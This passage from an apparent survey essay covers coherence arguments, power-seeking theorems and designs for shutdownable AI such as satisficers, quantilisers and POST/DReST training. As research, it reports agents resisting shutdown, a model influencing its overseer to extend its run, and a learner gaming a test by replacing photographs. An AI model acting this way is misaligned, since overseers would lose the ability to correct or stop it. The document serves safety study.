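But unlike the fruit trader, this agent doesn't strictly prefer every swap it makes, so it is free to refuse the ones it doesn't prefer. It can adopt the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+ for the album, the rule forbids it to take A, because A is worse than A+. It keeps the album and loses nothing. It also hasn't acted against any of its preferences, because it never preferred A to the album.

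The critic argues that the rule works in every such case if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent will give up A+ only if it can then reach an outcome that isn't worse, so the rule always leaves it an acceptable option. Without foresight, it might give up the egg and dollar and then find that it can get only a plain egg. The critic would attribute that loss to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. So an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, and therefore without being an expected utility maximiser.

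One commenter replied that this was too narrow an idea of a coherence theorem, and proved a simple one: if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences are not circular. The commenter acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. The critic accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent must maximise expected utility. The commenter also said that others had already questioned whether AIs must have preferences about everything, and that no plain-English summary of a theorem lists all its assumptions. The two eventually agreed on most of the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) presents another simple theorem, for a world in which each action has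 exactly one result and values concern only the final state.

The objection also applies to the other three axioms, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them assume complete preferences. It doesn't help the fruit trader, which really does prefer each new fruit to the one it holds. But the trader's losses show only that an agent should avoid circular preferences, and expected utility theory requires much more than that. The shutdown proposals that use incomplete preferences depend on an agent being able to avoid circular preferences without having complete ones.

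Following the rule also takes memory and planning, so the agents best able to keep incomplete preferences safely are fairly capable ones. This counts somewhat against the view that greater capability will remove incomplete preferences.

### When a leak is not worth mending

The philosopher Adam Bales challenges the argument in his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists three claims that would together let us predict how AI will behave: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. Bales rejects all three.

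For the second, Bales points to the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller risk. Each penny buys a little safety, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its behaviour looks strange. Bales suggests that an AI might behave like this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily be easy to cheat, because it would still have to consider whether a stranger's offer was the best use of its money.

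Whether an AI will avoid exploitation depends partly on whether doing so would save more money than it costs. To check its preferences for circles, an agent with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare, and one with a million options has about 500 billion. The agent might also never meet anyone who knows which trades to offer it. If a full check costs $100 and its circular preferences would only ever lose it $30, checking leaves the agent $70 worse off.

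One reply is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI competent and will keep the systems that work best, so the inconsistencies that matter should disappear. Small losses can also add up quickly. A program that made a thousand swaps a second with the fruit trader would take $36,000 in an hour, and a $100 check would be cheap by comparison.

Even so, the trader may not need the full check. A rule such as "don't buy back what you have just sold" would stop this money pump while leaving the trader's preferences circular. So pressure to avoid losses doesn't always push an agent to acquire a utility function. It may often produce an agent that keeps its inconsistent preferences and adds rules to limit the losses they cause.

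### Where the climb starts

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, named the wider idea in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. Convergent rationality is the thesis that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, even if they start with nothing much like a goal.

A program that learns to label photographs can't reach 100% accuracy by getting better at labelling if some of the test photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify. But if it could replace all the test photographs with photographs of cats, it could answer "cat" every time and get a perfect score. An agent that cared only about accuracy would do this. In Krueger's experience, typical learning programs of this kind don't, even when they have the opportunity. On a strong version of the thesis, they would start to do it if they had enough capacity and enough pressure to improve.

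Krueger suspects that this is wrong, and compares self-improvement to counting. If you start at zero and keep adding one, you can reach any whole number, but you never reach ω, the first infinite ordinal. You can reach ω + 1 by adding one only if you are already at ω. An imperfectly rational agent might likewise keep improving itself without ever crossing certain limits. The labelling program can't correct its failure to tamper with the photographs if it never considers tampering. Krueger adds that rationality is not really a single scale, and that developers can to some extent choose how much of it to build in, for instance by making a system that ignores the future.

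Grace describes a system that might never start to become more rational. It tidies a house reliably using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Nothing in it would make it reflect on its preferences, so a money-pump argument would not lead it to make them consistent.

But these limits might not hold. Krueger recalls an agent without memory that learned to store information in its surroundings, and a commenter recalls a simulated robot that stored information in the position of its arms, though both had trouble finding the original report. Random changes followed by selection could also push a system across a boundary it would never cross by improving itself. And Krueger thinks it is broadly right that the easiest way for training to solve a complicated task may be to produce a planner inside the system.

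Another commenter argued that if the thesis has even a 1% chance of being true, any safety plan that relies on its being false needs strong evidence. Krueger mostly agreed, but he would rather ask which work reduces the risk fastest. That work might include making doubtful methods somewhat safer. He also wouldn't be very reassured if the thesis were false, because he thinks an AI with many human-like biases could still thoroughly outcompete people.

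### Building a better successor

An agent that can't become strongly rational itself might build another that is strongly rational from the start. A commenter on Krueger's essay imagined an otherwise rational AI that is certain 51 is prime, whatever the evidence. When it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in this certainty, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor finds that 3 × 17 = 51, so it doesn't share the flaw.

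The commenter thought that some preferences could disappear in a similar way. For example, a paperclip maximiser might also hate a particular string of characters appearing on paper. Others could threaten to print the string to get what they want from it. If it builds a successor that doesn't mind the string, nobody has a reason to make the threat, so the string is less likely to appear.

Both of these agents are almost perfectly rational, with one small flaw added for the example. The commenter acknowledged this and allowed that something as disorderly as a human might not develop the same way. The fruit trader shows how such an agent could get stuck when choosing a successor. Three consistent rankings each keep two of its three preferences. A successor with the first would choose apples, one with the second would choose pears, and one with the third would choose quinces. If the trader judges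 these successors by the fruit they would choose, it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so its preferences among successors are circular too. But if it gave up and picked one at random, the successor would still be consistent.

A successor can also inherit the original AI's oddities. An AI that cares only about the next hour has a goal that keeps changing as time passes. In another commenter's example, it builds a successor that cares only about the first hour of its own existence. That goal is stable, and aeons later the successor is still putting the universe's resources into time travel and worrying that its clock is wrong. Krueger answered that an AI that only ever optimised its current decision probably wouldn't build a successor, except by accident. He also suspects that an agent's own reasoning may not allow it to endorse a successor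 that reasons in a fundamentally different way. Salib's argument about self-improvement also applies here, since an AI that does care about its goals has to worry that the successor won't share them.

These obstacles matter much less if people ask for the successor and somebody learns how to build it, since an AI with muddled preferences could still be excellent at engineering. So the possibility that people ask for a strongly rational successor is a better reason to expect one than anything a weakly rational AI would want.

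### The size of the leak

How much an inconsistency hurts an agent depends on the agent's other abilities. If the fruit trader earns a million dollars a year from other work, losing $30 reduces its income by 0.003%, which no competitor would notice.

A more serious case is an agent that could double its resources every year but loses a tenth of the total each year to conflicts among its own preferences, so it grows by 80% a year instead of 100%. After ten years it has about 357 times what it started with, whereas without these losses it would have 1,024 times. A perfectly consistent rival that started with the same amount and grew by 50% a year would have only about 58 times that amount.

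If people are the slower rival, the agent's inconsistency gives them little protection. They would be safer if it lost resources much faster. An agent that lost six-tenths of its resources each year would shrink by a fifth annually, even after growth. But if the agent also has a consistent twin that starts with equal resources, the twin will hold about three-quarters of their combined resources after ten years and nearly nine-tenths after twenty. Competition between similar AIs could therefore favour consistent ones even if no AI ever made its own preferences consistent.

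Grace points out that how fast any such change happens and how much goal-directedness a disaster requires are empirical questions. Without answers to them, she argues, we can conclude little from a pressure towards consistency alone. She thinks humans may not be very far along the spectrum from thermostats to utility maximisers, but are already close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

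## A choice between one option and two: power-seeking without perfect rationality

Mathematical theorems provide some of the evidence on how close to a utility maximiser an agent must be before it seeks power. These theorems are about when agents keep their options open, and some cover agents that choose noisily or settle for whatever is good enough.

*Optimal policies tend to seek power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), begins with perfectly rational agents that move through a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. One example is a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player crosses a maze and avoids ghosts. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him immediately, but if he goes right, he can finish at either a cherry or an apple.

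They define the power of a position, roughly, as the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the ghost, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Averaged over all six orders, the ghost is worth 5 points and the better of the two fruits is worth 8.33. Pac-Man therefore has more power if he goes right, which is also his best move in four of the six orders.

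Turner and colleagues proved something similar for a large class of environments. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left with the outcomes relabelled. Suppose also that no other move leads to any of these futures. Then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour going right as favour going left. Models of this kind usually treat shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so it has only one possible future. Turner and colleagues inferred that optimal agents would generally avoid shutdown if they could, and conjectured that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

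### Dropping the assumption of optimality

No real AI system is optimal, so critics could dismiss this as another result about imaginary agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. The paper treats an agent as a decision rule with a setting that somebody can change, such as its utility function. The rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it favours death, the same fixed rearrangement of the setting makes it favour survival.

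An optimal Pac-Man goes to the ghost when the ghost is worth 10 points. If we swap the ghost's points with the cherry's, he goes to the cherry, and if we swap them with the apple's, he goes to the apple. Each order of the point values that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival. No two orders that favour death share a counterpart, so four orders favour survival and two favour death. In general, if there are *n* such swaps and they never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour survival as favour death. If going right led to 500 times as many options as going left, it would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

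A rule that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, because no change of setting affects it. But Turner and Tadepalli show that many imperfect rules are, and they compare four agents at Pac-Man's fork:

- The optimal agent takes the ending worth the most points.
- The noisy agent follows what economists and psychologists call a Boltzmann rule. Its chance of taking an ending is proportional to e raised to the power of the points divided by a "temperature", which sets how noisy it is. At a temperature of 1, it takes the 10-point ending 99.3% of the time.
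- The satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3 points.
- The contrary agent takes the ending worth the fewest points.

The table gives the probability that each agent goes right, towards the two fruits.

| Points for cherry, apple, ghost | Optimal | Noisy | Satisficer | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 100% |
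| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 100% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

All four averages are two-thirds because, over the six orders, each ending is worth 10 points twice, 5 points twice and 0 points twice. A rule that depends only on the points therefore selects each ending a third of the time on average, and two of the three endings are on the right. A Pac-Man who picked an ending at random would also go right two-thirds of the time.

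The satisficer's tendency is weaker than its average suggests, because it favours survival in only two of the six orders and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli describe all four agents as strictly favouring survival in two-thirds of the orders, which doesn't match their figures for the satisficer. Their theorem still holds for the satisficer because it never favours death. The proof also covers quantilisers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions, if that set gives every outcome the same probability.

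Another of their rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. This rule has no goal, but it is retargetable and goes right on five numbers out of six. So the theorem counts options and does not measure how purposefully an agent acts. It refutes the idea that only a perfect maximiser would tend to keep its options open, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that would fight to survive from a rule as simple as this one.

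The count also depends on attaching utility to outcomes. If utility can instead attach to any exact sequence of moves, as in the utility function that makes a twitching robot a perfect maximiser, there is no general tendency to survive, because every opening move leads to equally many sequences.

### Choosing a destination and getting there

Each agent in the table can reach whichever ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli's longer example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows more clearly why this matters. The player climbs and jumps through rooms full of traps to collect keys, swords and other treasure, and starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every action except down leads to death. An agent that picks its first action at random will die four times out of five. More of its options now lead to death than to survival, so the same kind of counting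 makes death the more likely outcome.

Now suppose an agent picks a final screen at random from all those it could reach in 1,000 moves, then plays whatever moves will take it there. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, because there are more rooms to be in and more combinations of score and treasure. This agent will therefore nearly always survive and leave. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing moves at random to turning a steering wheel at random, and choosing a final screen at random to driving to a random destination.

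An agent can therefore be very irrational in choosing its goal and still tend to keep its options open, as long as it is competent at achieving the goal it chooses. It can even have a new goal for each attempt, but if its goal keeps changing during an attempt, it may never achieve one.

Retargetability thus depends partly on ability. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, couldn't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* whichever treasure it received rewards for, so no change of reward could retarget it. Suppose a better system can explore three more rooms and find a sword, while the first room contains only a key. If the system stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, and swapping the two values will make it leave to get the sword.

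Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning systems generally become more retargetable as they become more impressive. They wrote in 2022 that agents trained by reward were not yet dangerous in this way because they could not learn the complicated series of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. On this view, better training would remove the incompetence that kept those agents safe.

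### Twenty steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If a single slip ruins the plan, its chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a plan of 100 steps, it is about 0.6%. This compounding of errors is the best argument that noise will protect people from a weakly rational AI. An AI that is good at short tasks might fail at a long and secret one. It will do even worse if its behaviour also becomes less consistent as tasks get longer, as some experiments on language models have found.

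But the calculation assumes that the agent can't retry a failed step. If it can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the original error rate. The 20-step plan then succeeds 95% of the time and the 100-step plan 78%.

A retry helps only if the agent notices the slip, can still undo it, and won't necessarily repeat it. An agent that always repeats its mistakes is back to a 36% chance of success. People can also make slips harder to recover from. If they catch half of the agent's slips and shut it down each time, the 20-step plan succeeds 59% of the time. So the protection from noise depends heavily on whether people are watching and can act before the agent corrects itself.

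The averages in the table don't show any of this. Raising the noisy agent's temperature from 1 to 5 reduces how often it takes the 10-point ending from 99.3% to 67%, yet over the six orders it still goes right exactly two-thirds of the time. If a plan requires the agent to pick the best of three such options 20 times in a row, it succeeds 87% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about once in 3,500 attempts at a temperature of 5.

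### From useful power to catastrophe

Pac-Man's move to the right harms nobody, and several more steps are needed to show that a preference for open options leads to the destruction of humanity. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few of them try to become billionaires, because trying would take up their lives and probably fail.

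Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a further gap in the argument for catastrophe, which needs AIs that will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, not just AIs that seek some power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can want power without wanting to obliterate every competitor.

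Gallow also investigates how much we could predict from rationality alone. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent and ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to acquire resources. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds only three biases: Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later.

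The bias towards preserving desires works much like Pac-Man's fork. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will take the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep them two-thirds of the time.

However, an agent that wants more choices later may risk its survival to get them. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up many more plans than the safe option, so all else being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. Her chance of surviving five rounds is 40%.

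Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligent AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe. His result also matters for the critics' premise that the paperclip scenario needs a strongly rational agent, because Sia is perfectly rational and we can still predict very little about her. The paperclip maximiser is easier to predict because we know its goal and, in the story, more resources always mean more paperclips.

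### Does the number of options matter?

One of Thorstad's objections to the 2021 theorems is that they make an AI's behaviour depend on how a model represents shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the AI does harmless things such as counting sheep. It can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. The same thing happens at Pac-Man's fork if we list three ways for the ghost to kill him. Three of the five endings are then on the left, so the four agents' average chance of going right falls to 40%.

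If AIs would choose Dreamland, developers could make them safe by offering it to them. If a sensible AI would instead regard the many sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, even when shutdown is a single state. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer.

A defender of the theorems could reply that an AI that wants paperclips will get none in Dreamland, however many other things it can do there. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing something about what the AI wants. The theorems were attractive because they seemed to predict power-seeking without that knowledge.

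Thorstad also doubts that a real agent's goals resemble a random arrangement of values. He says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values among the four outcomes would favour a crime. But he was never likely to have those shuffled values, and adding more possible crimes to the list does not make it more likely. He thinks an intelligent AI with reasonably good training could similarly come to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, and that this need not be luck.

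He offers some evidence that language models already understand what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained why that would be wrong. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about how an AI would behave during a long task with real consequences.

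Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world, and that the results are not worrying if an AI's goals match human interests. They argue that useful training methods have to be retargetable, because developers want them for many different tasks, and that gaining power would help achieve most of the goals such methods could produce. How worrying this is depends on how much of an AI's motivation its developers fail to control. If training reliably produces the goals that developers want, it hardly matters how many other goals were possible.

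### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney finds more truth than Gallow does in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and he tries to state it for expected utility maximisers without the theorems' detailed assumptions about rewards. In the simplest of his four definitions, an agent has more power in position A than in position B if from A it could bring about everything it could from B, and something more. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should then think it more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

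Few real choices are like that, because most open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An easily pleased agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1, should rule out the bad one. Its expected utility is then 1, compared with 0.92 if it boosts a good one. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, should boost that outcome. Its expected utility is then 0.25, compared with 0.11 if it rules out a bad one.

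Neither option gives an agent more power in a sense that would let us predict its choice without knowing its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could let us make such predictions in every case.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Suppose taking power now gives the agent a 99% chance of whichever of the ten outcomes it chooses and a 1% chance of its worst outcome. If it does nothing, all ten are equally likely. Taking power raises the easily pleased agent's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.99, and the hard-to-please agent's from 0.1 to 0.99. Both would take power if doing so had no other drawbacks.

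The two agents would accept very different risks. If a failed attempt would lead to the worst outcome, the easily pleased agent should try only if the chance of failure is below about 9%, whereas the hard-to-please agent should try unless that chance is nearly 90% or more. Tarsney likewise says that near-absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they already had very good prospects or stood to lose a great deal by seeking power. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

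Even near-absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will each go along with any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't give way, which is what people fear from an AI with unintended goals.

Tarsney thinks the exact probability of power-seeking matters less than it might seem, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it is more useful to ask how likely such an agent would be to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would have bad consequences.

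His agents are perfectly rational, but an agent that is hard to please hardly needs perfect rationality to seek power. Suppose both agents choose by the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 0.2, and that taking power carries no risk beyond the 1%. The hard-to-please agent still takes power 99% of the time, and the easily pleased agent only 61%. Noise in this choice mainly reduces power-seeking by the agent that had little to gain from power.

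## Agents designed to be less than fully rational

If AI were dangerous only when strongly rational, developers could make it safe by designing agents that fall short of strong rationality. Researchers have proposed satisficers and quantilisers, which don't look for the best option; agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences; and language agents, which follow goals stated in ordinary words. Limits like these can reduce performance, and training for performance may gradually remove them.

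### Good enough

A satisficer has a standard and accepts any option that meets it. Suppose a factory's AI has to fill an order for a million paperclips, and it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It finds three:

- Run the factory as usual: 96%
- Add a night shift: 97%
- Seize control of a nearby steelworks: 99.9%

A maximiser that cared only about the order would seize the steelworks. The satisficer finds all three plans acceptable, because its standard covers only the chance of success, not the means. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, people's safety depends on which one it thinks of first. If its owner raises the standard to 98%, only the steelworks plan passes, so the satisficer does what the maximiser would. It might also build a maximiser to fill the order, since doing so could easily meet the standard too.

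*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, in which people settle for good enough instead of optimising. People do this all the time without resorting to extreme measures. Someone who wants a good enough flat, for example, looks through the listings and doesn't consider driving out a family. Such behaviour is harmless because people consider only a limited range of options and care about other things too.

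If the standard is modest, satisficing makes the factory only a few percentage points less reliable. But developers who want better results will raise the standard, and if the drastic plans are also the most reliable, raising it will rule out the mild plans first.

One possible fix is to forbid certain means. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes an AI that compares options first by how well they respect its duties and uses expected value only to break ties. Since almost any action carries some tiny risk of killing someone, the AI rounds the expected breach of duty before comparing. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest thousandth. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI may accept that risk if it has a good reason. A 1% risk of killing one person counts as −0.01, and a one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people counts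 as −1,000, so no number of paperclips can justify either if another plan rounds to zero.

Barrington argues that such an AI would face no pressure from its environment to become an expected utility maximiser. He accepts, however, that it would have a motive to find loopholes in its duties (the nearest unblocked neighbour problem again), so developers would have to specify those duties precisely and train the AI adequately to follow them.

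### The best one per cent

A quantiliser limits which actions the agent is likely to take in the first place. Jessica Taylor proposed the design while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would do the job like this:

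1. Start with a trusted set of actions, such as the plans human traders follow, and the probability of each.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction, *q*, measured by probability.
4. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

Suppose the trusted set contains a million equally likely plans, one of which would cause a crash, and *q* is 0.01. The AI keeps the best 10,000 plans and picks one at random. If the crash plan is among them, the AI has a one in 10,000 chance of picking it. A maximiser would always pick the crash plan if it was the most profitable.

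The same reasoning gives a general bound. The actions that the AI keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it divides the probability of each by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If action *a* has probability D(*a*) in the trusted set and leads to a bad outcome with probability h(*a*), the outcome's probability under the trusted set is

p = Σ D(a) × h(a)

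and under the quantiliser it is at most

Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = p/q.

If *p* is one in a million and *q* is 0.01, the limit is 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which action is harmful. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains that Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If an agent strongly favours an action that is rare in the trusted set, that action might be the source of all the unforeseen harm.

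The guarantee depends on how rare harmful actions are in the trusted set. If one trader in a hundred commits fraud, and fraud pays best, the top 1% of plans are all fraudulent. *p*/*q* is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the bound offers no protection, and the AI commits fraud every time. An action may also have different effects when an AI takes it. One trader can sell a large holding harmlessly, but a thousand copies of an AI all selling at once might start a crash.

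The bound also covers only a single choice. Over 1,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.5%. The bound protects less well against harm that takes several steps. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, and human traders make each of them independently one time in a hundred, so they make all three one time in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each trade separately, with *q* at 0.01, could make all three with certainty. If it chose the whole sequence at once, the limit would again be one in 10,000, but it would have to plan everything in advance. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and links it to an assumption that costs are independent. Harm that builds up over several steps can violate that assumption.

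A quantiliser loses some usefulness because the bound that limits rare bad outcomes also limits rare good ones. If one trusted research plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.01 will choose it at most one time in 10,000. The developers can lower *q*, which *Explained simply quantilizers* describes as making the agent more effective and riskier. At a *q* of one in a million, the agent can always choose the best plan, but it no longer has any protection against a one-in-a-million crash.

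Training can have the same effect even if nobody changes *q*. If developers train a model to imitate the best 1% of its own attempts, treat the result as the new trusted set, and do this three times, the total selection is again one in a million. The question is mostly hypothetical for now, since *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Gaps in preference and the off switch

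Satisficers and quantilisers restrict how hard an agent optimises. Another approach lets the agent optimise but tries to remove its reason to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why this is difficult. Under fairly standard assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down will reliably prevent shutdown, and one with the opposite preference will cause it. An agent with complete preferences would therefore have to value the two exactly equally, which Barrington calls nearly impossible to achieve.

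Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes incomplete preferences instead. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that collects coins would prefer four coins to two in runs of the same length, but it would have no preference between two coins in a short run and 400 in a long one. It would pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it could in that time. These gaps in its preferences need not expose it to sure losses, as the example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album showed.

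Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral about shutdown, which roughly means that it won't give up coins or other resources to change when shutdown happens. Suppose a short run and a long run are equally likely, and the agent will collect 10 coins in a short run or 20 in a long one. It could distract its overseer, which would cost one coin in either case but raise the chance of a long run to 90%. Its expected total would rise from 15 coins to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18, so an agent that maximises expected coins would distract the overseer. A neutral agent compares 9 coins with 10 in the short run and 19 with 20 in the long run, so it leaves the overseer alone.

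In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train agents of this kind with a reward scheme called DReST. The agent plays the same small grid game many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the game. Its reward is higher when it collects a larger share of the coins available in a game of that length, and lower the more often it has already chosen that length. The agent therefore earns most by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can each time.

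Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks in this way and tested them on new grids. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that chooses two lengths equally often. They defined usefulness as the average share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. With ordinary rewards, agents scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. With DReST, they scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues did not expect the gain in usefulness, and suspect that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

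In another test, a small language model received 100 prompts in which it could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer. It chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST. But 47% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so the model might only have become more random.

A later account of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, includes a test that addresses this doubt. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. They then tested the models on 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. Like the choice about distracting the overseer, these prompts let a model raise its expected score by making a longer run more likely, while lowering its score for either length.

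| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the long run, when free to choose | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Extra randomness would have moved each model's chance of paying towards 50%. Instead, Qwen's fell well below 50%, and Llama's, which started below 50%, fell further. This is decent evidence that the training taught the models something like neutrality. But Llama learned it too broadly and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when a delay would have improved its score at both lengths.

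How much safety the change provides depends on how people run the model. A model that always chose its most likely option would almost never give something up to delay shutdown. A model that chose at random, using Qwen's probabilities after training, would have about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent opportunities. The models were also small, chose from written options and had no real chance to escape.

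Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents give up too much. A longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 1,000, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time. He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: you will either go to jail or not, and in either case you would rather not have paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. The experiments' measure of usefulness similarly leaves out the effect of the agent's choice, since it scores an agent only against what was possible in the time it chose.

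Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley answers that a neutral agent would behave like an expected utility maximiser that was certain it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. It could still plan far ahead if it expected to run for a long time. But if a flat battery counted as shutdown, the agent might not use any resources to recharge, and people would have to recharge it.

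Thorstad also doubts that a remedy with such serious drawbacks is necessary. An AI that cares even moderately about people could treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. He compares this to his dog, which drops whatever it has picked up in the street when told to, even though it would rather keep it. His argument holds only if the AI cares enough about what people want. Cullen and colleagues offer POST as a backstop in case it doesn't. An AI with the wrong goal could still do harm under POST until somebody noticed and switched it off.

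POST also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown. In a reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, one of the researchers conceded this but argued that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable copy without neutrality would probably require a new round of training. The researcher also argued that people would be likely to notice, because a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

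Later training is a more ordinary threat to neutrality. The grid agents trained on ordinary rewards were not neutral, because longer runs usually offered more coins. A company that made a model neutral and then rewarded it for finishing long tasks would be rewarding it for running longer. The published experiments end with the DReST training, so they did not test whether neutrality would survive further training.

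### Goals in plain words

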